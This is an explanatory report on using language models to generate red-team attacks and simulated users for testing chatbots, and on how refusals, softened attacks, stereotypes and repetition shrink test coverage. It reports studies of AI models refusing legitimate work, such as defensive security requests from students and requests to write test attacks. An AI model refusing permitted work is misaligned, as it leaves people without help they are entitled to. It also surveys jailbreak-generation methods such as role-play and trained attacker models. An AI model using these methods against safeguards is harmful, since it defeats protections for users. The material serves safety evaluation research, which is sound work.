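# Safety-Trained Models as Red-Team Generators: Which Attacks and Users They Leave Out

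## How language models are used to test other language models

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its faults before the public does. Companies that develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, red-team each new model before they release it. At first people wrote the attacks, but now other language models write many of them. These models either write single hostile requests or play a member of the public through a whole conversation.

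The models used as testers have often had the same training as the products they test, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests and behave well. If a developer trains a model not to write manipulative messages and then asks it to play a manipulator, it may play a pushy salesman quite well but refuse to play a cult recruiter. It may also agree to play a controlling husband but have him apologize at the first objection. If real husbands of that sort later use the chatbot being tested, the developer won't have seen how it responds to them.

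### The generator, the target and the judge

A test of this kind has three parts. The generator is the model that writes the messages sent to the target, which is the model under test. Researchers call the generator an attacker when it is used to draw out harmful output, and a user simulator when it writes the human side of a conversation. The judge, usually another language model or a smaller classifier, labels the target's answer as a failure or not.

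In a mild case, a developer wants to know whether its chatbot will give bad medical advice under pressure. Someone writes a description of a user, a man in his fifties who feels well and wants to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets without asking his doctor. He gets impatient and will falsely claim that a nurse has already agreed. The generator uses this description to write the man's first message, and the target replies as it would to any customer. The generator then presses again, perhaps by saying that the man's brother stopped taking his own tablets and came to no harm. After several turns, the judge uses a rubric to check whether the chatbot told the man to go ahead at any point in the transcript. The developer repeats the test with other users and other aims, and counts the failures.

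The usual count is the attack success rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a standard test for comparing attack methods, define it for a harmful behavior *y* and *N* test cases *x*₁ to *x*ₙ (with *n* = *N*) as

ASR = (1/*N*) Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

Here *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the target's answer to test case *i*, and *c* is 1 if the judge finds the behavior in that answer and 0 otherwise. If the chatbot tells the user to stop taking his tablets in 6 of 200 conversations, the rate is 3%.

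Suppose the description calls for an impatient liar, but the generator plays the man as an honest worrier who thanks the chatbot for its concern and promises to ring the surgery. The judge correctly passes the conversation. If this happens in 40 of the 200 conversations, those 40 still count toward *N*, and the 3% now describes a test with fewer liars than the developer believes. If the generator refuses and the developer drops the case, that case is also removed from *N*. Either way, the test has lost coverage, meaning the share of the relevant kinds of attack, harm and user that it reaches, and the attack success rate alone doesn't show the loss.

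### From hired people to generated attacks

Hiring people to attack a chatbot is laborious. One of the fullest accounts of it is Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). The team asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to talk to a chatbot and make it behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks. Most of the workers came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where the team paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. The team thought this would be expensive, and possibly slow, to do at scale. It also worried about how the work would affect the workers, so after interviewing professional content moderators, it added warnings to the instructions and let workers keep to subjects they could tolerate. Most of the workers turned out to enjoy the task.

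The collection of human-written attacks had gaps. About 50 workers wrote some 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused a template that asked for an insulting word for a particular group beginning with a particular letter, changing the group and letter each time. This let them earn more per hour but was a poor way to find new faults. Nobody asked for harmful computer code, although the models had learned partly from code. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff got one model to misbehave by asking it to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. Of the 115 workers who answered a survey about themselves, none gave an age under 25, two were 65 or over and one was Hispanic. The human red team also left people out, which is relevant when criticizing generated attacks for doing so.

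Earlier the same year, Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) argued in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that handwritten tests cost too much, which limits their number and variety. They used models for all three parts of the loop instead. The target was a chatbot built from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). The generator was also Gopher, but prompted with the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher that they had trained to recognize offensive replies.

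The generator produced half a million different questions from that one prompt, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues then tried to raise that rate by showing the generator examples of questions that had worked, training it on such questions, and finally using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each success so that it does more of whatever succeeded. The most heavily rewarded generator drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible" because it had learned that asking what someone would do if they were invisible worked well on this chatbot.

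Perez and colleagues also compared the generated questions with opening questions that paid human adversaries had written for an older dataset. Of the human questions, 36% were offensive in themselves, compared with 2.3% of those from the plain generator and at most 19% of those from the rewarded ones. Safety training cannot explain the gap, because Gopher had had none. The prompt is probably part of the explanation, since it asked for questions without asking for offensive ones. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models find different faults and that developers should use both.

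Both are still in use, but models now do much of the work. At Anthropic and OpenAI, at least, generated attacks and simulated users are a standard part of testing before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of those models, describes a procedure much like the blood-pressure example. Experts on the company's usage policy write down a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes what the user says. One set of tests, on covert influence campaigns, has sixteen scenarios and produces ten conversations from each. People chose the scenarios, but the generator largely determines how much the ten conversations differ and whether the user in them is as devious as the expert intended. Anthropic also runs automated audits, in which a model conducts the whole investigation, and it used them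 again for Mythos 5.2, as the forum writer cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

OpenAI relies more on attacker models than on simulated characters. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse. Attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training data, in case Astra had learned only the habits of one attacker. In a second test, the attackers converse with the target and adapt their approach to its answers. The target passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. This is a severe standard, but it covers only the sorts of attack that those attackers produce.

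### How a model becomes a generator

A generator's behavior comes from several rounds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, so it can continue almost anything in it, whether a recipe or a fraudster's letter. Assistant training then teaches it to follow instructions and to be helpful, clear and polite. Safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful content.

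Developers may train a model to be helpful and harmless at the same time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes pretraining followed by human feedback, training on written principles, and training in chosen character traits, all meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. Ganguli and colleagues used a single scoring model to reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, because a model trained only to be harmless could succeed by refusing to help. When one reward covers both goals, no one can tell from the finished model which goal made its villains so mild.

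This requires versions of the model whose training stopped at different points. A base model has been through pretraining only. A helpful-only model has learned to follow instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. Developers keep such versions in house, partly to find out what a model can do when it does not refuse. A refusal-ablated model is a released model that had safety training and was later altered to refuse less.

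Researchers can ask the base, helpful-only and released versions of one model for the same thousand manipulators to see which stage of training narrows the range. If the range is wide in the base model but narrow in the helpful-only model, assistant training is the likely cause, and removing the safety training would not restore the lost manipulators. If the range stays wide in the helpful-only model and narrows in the released one, the evidence points to safety training. A study that compares only the base and released models cannot separate these two cases, and readers can easily mistake its result for a finding about safety. A refusal-ablated model provides even weaker evidence. It may write an attack that its parent would refuse to write, but still in the parent's manner, because whoever altered it was targeting the refusals.

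Anthropic's descriptions of "helpful-only" models vary. The 2025 card describes versions from which Anthropic removed safeguards and other harmlessness training. The card for Fable 5.1 describes a version without any safeguards, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 mentions a helpful-only variant with "reduced safety training". If a variant retains some safety training, comparing it with the released model will understate the effect of safety training. Anthropic does have the material for a good comparison, because its audit of Mythos 5.1 used both Claude Mythos 5 and a helpful-only variant of it as investigators, but the main published scores average over the two.

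### Five ways to lose an attack

The first and most visible cause is refusal, in which the generator declines to write the attack or play the character. In sanitization, the generator complies but makes the attack or character milder or simpler than the developer asked, as when it turned the impatient liar into a worrier. In stereotyping, the generator is asked for a certain kind of person and supplies only the most familiar version. In mode collapse, the generator tends to give a few similar answers where many different ones would be valid, so a thousand conversations may contain only a dozen ideas. Reward for success narrows a test when developers train the generator on whatever works and it drops the attacks that work less often.

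Only some of these problems come from safety training. Refusal does, almost by definition. Sanitization is harder to attribute, because a model trained to be a courteous assistant may soften a rude character even if it has no tendency to avoid harmful content. Stereotypes can come directly from the pretraining text. Perez and colleagues, who used a base model, warned that a biased generator will favor some topics and groups of people over others, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly in the hope of covering the ones it favored less. Mode collapse could come from either assistant training or safety training, and finding out which requires experiments on models at different stages of training.

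Rewarding an attacker only for success makes its attacks repetitive, even if the model has had no safety training. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) explains that such an attacker overfits to the reward and repeats nearly the same successful attack. A generator that is prompted, with no reward, produces more varied attacks but seldom succeeds. The Gopher model that kept generating questions about invisibility was a base model trained with a reward, so switching to a less inhibited generator would not have addressed the cause of the repetition.

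## What coverage means and why its loss is hard to see

Refusal, sanitization, stereotypes and repetition all remove attacks from a test. A developer can measure coverage, and so tell how many attacks are missing, only with a list of the attacks the test should include. Researchers often lay out this list as a grid.

### A grid of harms, tactics and users

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid that crosses 14 kinds of harm, such as defamation and violent crime, with 11 styles of attack, such as slang, role play and posing as an authority. Judge models assign each attack to one of the 154 cells, and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one attack.

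That grid leaves out who is asking. A chatbot may handle a question about fasting well when it comes from a retired engineer and badly when it comes from a frightened fifteen-year-old. A test with simulated people therefore needs a third axis for kinds of user. The developer strikes out combinations that make no sense, such as a seven-year-old planning tax fraud, and calls the remaining set of cells *G*. If *n*(*g*) is the number of test conversations in cell *g*, then

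coverage = (number of cells in *G* with *n*(*g*) > 0) / (number of cells in *G*)

Counting cells matters because separate counts of risks and strategies can hide gaps. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a system that generates attacks on software agents, reached all 9 of its risk categories and all 12 of its strategies within its first 500 successful attacks. But for attacks that come from the agent's surroundings, it had reached only about 65 of the 108 possible pairs of risk and strategy. A coarse grid can also hide gaps. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage by how many of six threat categories the attacks activate, so a generator could activate all six while leaving out most of what each one contains.

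### An example with 100 cells

In an invented example, a developer's grid has 100 equally relevant cells. The target always fails in 10 of them and never in the other 90. Generator A writes equally often in every cell. Generator B never writes in 30 cells, including 2 of the 10 where the target fails, and writes equally often in the other 70.

A's attack success rate is 10/100, or 10%, and B's is 8/70, or 11.4%. By this measure B is the slightly better attacker, even though it can never find two of the ten failures. If the developer fixes the eight that B found and runs B again, the success rate drops to zero and the product ships with the other two.

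B's success rate could also have matched A's or fallen below it. If the 30 missing cells had contained three failures, B's rate would be 7/70, the same as A's. If they had contained six, perhaps because B avoided harsh material and the target was weakest there, B's rate would be 4/70, or 5.7%, and the product would look safer than it is. In the original example, 500 messages from each generator would produce about 50 failures for A and 57 for B, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

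An attacker model that succeeds often may still miss some kinds of attack. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), language models tried to break into the same vulnerable system across 400 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs but never reused a stolen credential, so, according to the paper, it may miss attacks that move from one service to another. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that an attacker's range can also shrink during training without its success rate falling.

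Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack's success rate estimates a probability over some distribution of harmful requests. Two rates are comparable only if they refer to comparable distributions, count success in the same way, and come from judges whose errors don't favor one side. One published comparison reported success rates of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older method, GCG. But Generation Exploitation's rate was based on the best of 392 answers to each request, while GCG's was based on a single answer. A request that works only 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

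Chouldechova and colleagues also read 160 requests that another study had labeled harmful. Some, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps, broke no reasonable policy. In a few categories, that study had reported success rates of 80% to 94% for requests that used no attack technique. This matters for sanitization in particular, because a generator that softens its requests can raise the success rate if the judge counts any helpful answer as a failure of the target.

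### Measures of variety

Many researchers report a diversity score next to the success rate. *OpenRT* (2026), an open-source red-teaming framework, treats a higher score as a sign of "more comprehensive coverage of the vulnerability space." Whether a higher score indicates broader coverage depends on what the score measures.

Self-BLEU measures repeated wording. BLEU is a score from machine translation that counts the short word sequences a sentence shares with a set of reference sentences. For a set *Q* of *N* attacks, self-BLEU compares each attack *q*ᵢ with all the others and takes the average:

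self-BLEU(*Q*) = (1/*N*) Σ BLEU(*q*ᵢ, *Q* without *q*ᵢ)

A low self-BLEU means little overlap, so researchers usually report 1 − self-BLEU as diversity. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which gives an attacker model personas to write from, keeps this as its main diversity measure to match earlier red-teaming work. Paraphrases can inflate the score. "Can I quit my tablets?" and "Would it be all right to come off the pills?" have almost no words in common but belong in one cell. The score can also be too low, because a sentence repeated with a different crime each time will count as repetitive even though it fills a whole row of the grid. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) separates diversity of form (how to say it) from diversity of content (what to say), and notes that it is fairly easy to get a lot of diversity in form with little in content.

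Mean pairwise embedding distance comes closer to content. An embedding model *φ* turns each attack into a list of numbers, so that attacks with similar meanings get similar lists. The measure is the average distance between all pairs:

*D* = (2 / (*N*(*N* − 1))) Σ (1 − cos(*φ*(*x*ᵢ), *φ*(*x*ⱼ))), over all pairs *i* < *j*

Averaging over pairs makes *D* very insensitive to missing cells. Suppose, generously, that all messages in one cell have the same embedding and that any two cells are at distance 1. Then *D* is the share of pairs that fall in different cells, which is about 1 − 1/*k* for *k* equally used cells. Generator A scores 0.990, and generator B, which has lost 30% of the grid, scores 0.986, less than half a percent lower.

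Meaningless text can also appear diverse. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that measures of form and measures of content agreed poorly, and that a random set of sentences could look diverse on both. A generator that produces gibberish or wanders off the subject would therefore look varied. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) adds that researchers mostly use embedding measures as all-purpose scores, without working out which component of diversity each one captures.

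Counting occupied cells measures coverage directly, and the results can differ considerably from what an embedding score would suggest. Wang and colleagues compared their own method with GFlowNets, an attacker-training method that they say accounts only for the diversity of embeddings. GFlowNets filled between 74% and 80% of the 154 cells, depending on the target, while their own method filled between 96% and 98%. They had trained their attackers to fill this grid, which partly explains the lead. The cells GFlowNets missed still show that an attacker can leave gaps without having been trained to refuse, because all these attackers started from GPT-2, an old base model with no refusal training.

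Counting cells has its own faults. The count rises with the number of samples, so a fair comparison of two generators needs the same number from each. It also counts a cell that received one message the same as a cell that received fifty. If 500 messages are spread evenly over 70 cells, each cell gets about seven. If the target fails one time in twenty in a cell, seven messages will miss the failure about 70% of the time, and the cell will still count as covered.

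Entropy over categories takes account of how evenly a generator spreads its messages. If *p*(*g*) is the share of messages in cell *g*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*(*g*) ln *p*(*g*)

and *e* raised to the power *H* is the "effective number" of cells, meaning the number of equally used cells that would give the same entropy. In the long run this is 100 for A and 70 for B, which is a clear signal. But a developer often doesn't know that there should be 100. Dividing *H* by its maximum over the cells that actually turned up gives B a perfect 1.0. Entropy also penalizes unevenness as if it were absence. A generator that puts half its messages in one cell and spreads the rest over the other 99 has an effective number of about 20, far below B's 70, although with enough messages it would find all ten failures.

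### Why more samples from the same generator don't help

If the grid is unknown or too large to list, statistics offers an apparent way out. I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on the problem while breaking the German Enigma ciphers: given a sample, how likely is it that the next item will be of a kind not yet seen? The Good–Turing estimate is

*f*₁ / *n*

where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and *n* is the size of the sample. If many kinds have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. If every kind has turned up several times, the sample is probably nearly complete.

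For generator B after 500 messages, the expected value of the estimate is (69/70) to the power 499, or about 0.0008. In roughly two runs out of three, B would have no cells seen exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. For generator A the expected value is about 0.0066, so by this measure A, which covers every cell, looks less complete than B, which misses 30. Yet if real users are spread evenly over the 100 cells, the chance that the next user falls in a cell B has never tested is 30%, nearly 400 times B's expected estimate.

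The arithmetic is correct, but it answers a question about B alone. The expected value of the estimate is a sum over cells,

Σ *p*(*g*)(1 − *p*(*g*))ⁿ⁻¹

where *p*(*g*) is the probability that B writes in cell *g*. For the 30 missing cells *p*(*g*) is zero, so they add nothing to the sum at any sample size. Another 5,000 messages from B would only push the estimate closer to zero.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the Good–Turing estimate to fuzzing, which means running a program on many machine-made inputs to see whether it crashes. One example is a week-long run on a library that reads image files. After twelve hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 447 paths through the program exactly once each, so the estimated chance that the next input would open a new path was about 7 in a million. By the end of the week, it had found 5,392 of an estimated 5,408 paths. A footnote adds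 that all such claims hold only for inputs this fuzzer can generate, a limit software testers have known for some time. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) also applies a Good–Turing method, using a language model's answers to estimate how much the model holds but has not yet expressed.

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) distinguishes between samples from real users and samples from a fuzzer. When real people try out a program, the share of defects reported exactly once is a cautious estimate of the share of future users who will meet a new one, but when a fuzzer does the sampling, the same fraction describes the fuzzer's own randomness. A model playing users belongs statistically with the fuzzer, even though its text reads as if real users wrote it.

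*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible correction to the estimate. Its method gives a developer an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure, and the bound stays valid however often the developer checks it. When the test tasks differ from real use, the method weights each discovery by *P*/*Q*, where *P* is the task's probability in real use and *Q* is its probability in the test. This requires a known limit on how large *P*/*Q* can get. For a cell that the generator never writes, *Q* is zero and *P*/*Q* has no limit, so the requirement isn't met.

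Li and colleagues point out that drawing a fixed share of the tasks from real use restores the limit. If that share is a tenth, the ratio can't exceed 10. In the invented example, if 50 of the 500 messages were real, about 15 of those 50 would fall in cells that B never writes, which is enough to expose the gap. This is harder to do in red teaming because dangerous users are rare, so a modest sample of ordinary traffic may contain none of them.

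A second generator can also reveal the gap. Suppose generator C also misses 30 cells, chosen independently of B's. About 150 of its 500 messages would land in cells B had left empty, and together the two would miss only about 9 cells. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) turns this into a procedure that estimates how likely each source's next item is to be new, then uses those estimates to choose which source to sample next.

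This reasoning depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If B and C learned to avoid the same things, C adds nothing, yet their agreement looks like confirmation. An analogy from software security suggests that shared gaps can be substantial. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners that look for passwords and keys exposed in web applications. Together, the scanners missed 27 of 194 known items (13.9%), which were found only by manual analysis. Two chatbots with similar safety training may well overlap more in what they miss than the nine scanners do, though that is a guess.

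### Trading success against variety and realism

Developers want attacks that succeed, differ from one another and resemble what people really type. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how these aims conflict. The team, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, used the released model Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) as the attacker, Llama 3.1 (8 billion) as the target and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, as the judge. The attacker wrote 20,000 prompts for each of 14 safety policies. The target answered each prompt five times, and a prompt counted as successful only if the judge found all five answers unsafe.

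Their coverage is the share of the 14 policies on which more than 10% of prompts succeeded. Diversity is the number of distinct topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy, found by clustering the prompts' embeddings. To measure fidelity, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, on real users' prompts from the ShareGPT collection, then measured its perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts a text poorly. Fidelity is the perplexity of real prompts divided by that of the generated ones, so a higher score means more lifelike wording.

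They first prompted the attacker without training it, sometimes nudging it toward real users' wording or telling it to avoid the topic of an earlier success. They then trained it on pairs of successful and unsuccessful prompts. In some versions they removed near-duplicates from the successful prompts, added pairs that favored lifelike wording, or did both.

| Attacker | Policies above 10% success | Average success | Topics | Fidelity |
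|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 64.3% | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Prompted, nudged toward users' wording | 57.1% | 12.6% | 175.9 | 0.498 |
| Prompted, told to change topic | 57.1% | 16.3% | 225.3 | 0.474 |
| Trained on successes | 92.9% | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained, near-duplicates removed | 85.9% | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
| Trained, lifelike wording favored | 85.9% | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
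| Trained, both changes | 85.9% | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Training only on successes raised the success rate from 21.1% to 56.2%, but the number of topics and the fidelity score both fell. Removing near-duplicates nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by less than four percentage points. The attacker with both changes beat the untrained one on every measure, but on each measure, some other attacker did better. Hu and colleagues call such results Pareto-optimal, meaning that no measure can improve without another getting worse. The table shows a trade-off among the trained attackers, but testing seven versions can't establish that nothing better exists.

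The first column depends on the target model as well as the attacker's prompts, so it doesn't measure coverage as this report uses the word. The same prompts scored 64.3% against Llama 3.1 and 78.6% against the Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models, because those targets were weaker. The attacker had also written 20,000 prompts for each policy that counted as uncovered. The topic count is closer to coverage, but it includes only successful attacks, and there is no list to compare it with, so nobody can say whether 346 topics is most of what matters or a small part. The count also depends on how similar two prompts must be to share a topic, although the attacker trained without near-duplicates had a higher count than the one trained on all successes at every setting the team tried.

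The fidelity score rates each prompt separately, so an attacker that wrote the same very typical question a thousand times would score well. Because every version of the attacker started from the same released model, the experiment measures how rewarding success changed the attacker's range, but not what earlier training had already removed.

### Who decides what is on the grid

A coverage score can reveal a missing kind of attack only if the list of categories includes that kind. Wang and colleagues took their 14 harms from the categories of Llama Guard and adapted their attack styles from an earlier method, Rainbow Teaming. They had to add one style, the straightforward request, because the earlier list had no category for a user who simply asks. They acknowledge that other categories would change the scores, and leave that test for later work. Their method stayed ahead when a second model,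 Qwen3.6, sorted the attacks again, but Qwen3.6 used the same 11 styles, so this checks the sorting and not the list of styles.

Grids based on a company's policy reflect the company's idea of what can go wrong, and they tend to describe harms in detail but say little about users. If a grid is based on past attacks, it is limited to what those attackers tended to try. A grid made from the attacks of Anthropic's crowdworkers, for instance, would have had no row for harmful code. Weighting the cells also takes judgment. Equal weights suit a developer who wants to find every fault, but someone has to decide whether a rare user planning a poisoning matters more than a thousand who want bad tax advice.

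A model that writes the grid may leave out the same cells it fails to fill. Suppose the developer asks generator B to write the grid because listing users by hand is tedious. If whatever keeps B from writing in 30 cells also keeps it from listing them, the grid will have only 70 cells. B then fills all 70, and coverage is 100%, entropy is at its maximum and the Good–Turing estimate is close to zero, even though the two failures are still there.

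How much of the gap carries over to a model's list of categories probably depends on its cause. A model that refuses to play a cult recruiter may still list "cult recruiter", and the empty cell will then be visible. Stereotypes and mode collapse are more worrying because they can narrow the list too. If a model can portray an abusive partner only as a shouting husband, it will likely list only him and omit the soft-spoken wife who controls the bank account.

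*AutoPI* (2026) faces a related circularity because it uses the same catalog of techniques to build attacks on software agents and to measure coverage. A high score might therefore only reflect how it made and labeled the attacks. To guard against this, it uses one procedure to label every attacker's successes by the techniques they actually show, and it adds an embedding measure that doesn't use the catalog. These checks can detect when an attacker's attacks are less varied than they were meant to be, but they can't supply techniques missing from the catalog.

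Using a model to sort material that came from people carries less risk. Li and colleagues tested their method on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. The model GPT-5.6 Sol described the failures, and clustering the descriptions gave 538 categories. The model couldn't leave out a kind of user who was already in the data, but it could still overlook a failure. Li and colleagues also assumed that any session an earlier judge had scored at 70 or above was free of failures, and didn't check it again. Their guarantee for imperfect judges therefore requires that every real failure have some chance of being checked reliably.

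No published experiment appears to have measured how many cells a model leaves out of its own grid. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. The model and a group of people who work with abusers, addicts or fraud victims could each list the users a chatbot should expect, and researchers could count the users that only the group listed.

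## When the generator refuses to write the attack

Attacks lost to refusal should be the easiest to notice, because the generator returns an apology instead. How much harm refusals do depends on which attacks the generator refuses to write and how the testing software handles the refusals.

### Refusals as missing data

Statisticians distinguish data that go missing at random from data whose absence depends on what they would have contained. If a generator refused one request in four whatever the subject, the developer could simply ask again and get the planned test at a slightly higher cost. Refusals that depend on the subject change what the test consists of. Suppose the developer plans to put a share *p*(*g*) of the attacks in cell *g* of the grid, and the generator refuses a share *r*(*g*) of the requests there. Of the attacks that reach the target, the share in cell *g* is

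*p*(*g*)(1 − *r*(*g*)) / Σ *p*(*h*)(1 − *r*(*h*)), summed over all cells *h*

If *r* is the same for every cell, it cancels out and the shares stay as planned. A cell where *r*(*g*) is 1 stays empty however many attacks the developer requests.

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants 1,000 attacks, half on mild subjects such as tax evasion and half on severe ones such as recruiting for a violent group. The target fails on 2% of the mild attacks and 20% of the severe ones, so the full set would have an attack success rate of 11%. The generator refuses 5% of the mild requests and 80% of the severe ones, which leaves 475 mild attacks and 100 severe ones. The measured rate depends on how the developer handles the 425 missing attacks.

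| What the developer does with refusals | Attacks in the count | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Has none to deal with | 1,000 | 11.0% |
| Drops them | 575 | 5.1% |
| Counts them as failed attacks | 1,000 | 3.0% |
| Asks up to three times, then drops them | 744 | 7.9% |
| Requests other attacks until there are 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% |

Every way of handling the refusals makes this target look safer than it is. If the 425 refusals had fallen evenly across both groups, dropping them would have left the rate at 11%. Topping up the set is the hardest mistake to catch later, because the finished set has the planned size and no sign of a gap. Retrying helps, but the developer would need 21 tries per request to get 99% of the severe attacks, assuming each try is independent.

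Reporting the two groups separately would recover the true rates, 2% and 20%, if the 100 severe attacks resemble the 400 missing ones. They may well not, since a generator that tends to refuse a subject probably writes only the tamest requests about it. Without that assumption, the developer can say only that the overall rate lies between 3%, if none of the refused attacks would have worked, and 45%, if all of them would have.

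### What testers do with refusals

Researchers sometimes remove problematic scenarios before running any conversations. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes experiments with Petri, a tool in which an auditor model acts out a scenario with the target. The team discarded 32 of the 181 scenario descriptions that came with Petri 2.0, some because they had triggered content filters and others because they didn't suit the experiment's format. That was reasonable in a study of realism, but a developer who did the same in a safety test could lose some of the most dangerous scenarios.

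Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, counted the attacking model's refusals as lost rounds. GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in a preliminary trial, so Owiredu-Ashley trained a version of Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) to write them instead. This attacker held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with three targets. When it refused, the software logged the refusal and moved to the next round without contacting the target. The attacker refused three times, always in conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini gave way in one of five conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 in two of five. Owiredu-Ashley warns that the lost rounds account for part of Gemini's apparent resistance.

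The effect was probably small, because Gemini's five conversations ran to about 41 rounds in total. The difference between one success and two also means very little in so small a sample. Owiredu-Ashley's tentative explanation for the pattern is more worrying. The attacker could read Gemini's refusals, which may have triggered what remained of the attacker's own safety training. If so, a target that refuses firmly also makes its attacker refuse to write attacks, and it scores better partly for that reason.

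Scoring refusals with other answers can also distort results. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) found this in audits for bias that asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, while the other two models refused none. Many audits discard refusals before scoring. When Kashif and colleagues included the refusals, the two judges that could tell answers apart rated most of them unbiased. Because Llama had refused more prompts about North Koreans, this made North Koreans look better treated. One judge had flagged answers about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as answers about Americans, and the ratio fell to 3.78 with refusals included.

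Here the models under test refused, but a generator's refusals are counted the same way. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the scores for the answers the models did give, and this recommendation also applies to generators.

This requires software that recognizes a refusal. On their second set of questions, an early version of the search pattern missed 20 refusals because Llama had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which lowered the measured ratio between the nationalities from 1.76 to 1.15. In a red-teaming pipeline, a missed refusal would go to the target as if it were an attack, and the target would pass easily. Other failures can also be mistaken for refusals. An earlier draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* attributed a 42% refusal rate to Claude Sonnet 4, but a check of the logs showed that the "refusals"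 were error messages from Anthropic's overloaded servers. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a study of models as judges, avoids one such confusion by recording provider-flagged refusals separately from answers its software can't read.

### Which requests models refuse

In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) 6.6%. These figures count vague or deflecting answers as refusals.

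Refusal rates varied widely by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing off a machine's weak points), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about incident response, and none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained terms associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other prompts. Part of this gap may come from differences between the tasks, because Campbell and colleagues sorted the students' prompts by keyword, although they call the two groups semantically equivalent.

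Models refused students who stated that they had authorization more often than those who didn't (21.8% versus 11.6%). The evidence here is better because Campbell and colleagues also rephrased the refused prompts without the statement, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. They suggest the models learned to associate such statements with people trying to trick them. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50%, was for prompts with both an attack term and a statement of authorization, but the published percentages imply that only about ten prompts had both.

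To see whether refusals removed whole subject areas, Campbell and colleagues compared each prompt with the ten closest to it in meaning, as measured by embeddings. Among the neighbors of refused prompts, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% among the neighbors of other prompts. A classifier that used only the embeddings predicted refusals fairly well, scoring 0.827 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used only attack terms and authorization scored 0.572. They conclude that the models react to how close a prompt is in meaning to harmful material, not just to keywords. That is plausible, but the second classifier was bound to do badly because only about one prompt in twenty contained an attack term.

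None of these students asked a model to write an attack on a chatbot, and all three models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current generator will refuse. The clustering is more likely to carry over, so a developer who requests attacks across many security topics should expect refusals to be concentrated in a few of them. The developer can't safely predict which topics from how dangerous they are, since hardening a server harms nobody and had the highest refusal rate. The developer also can't assume that explaining the purpose of the test will help.

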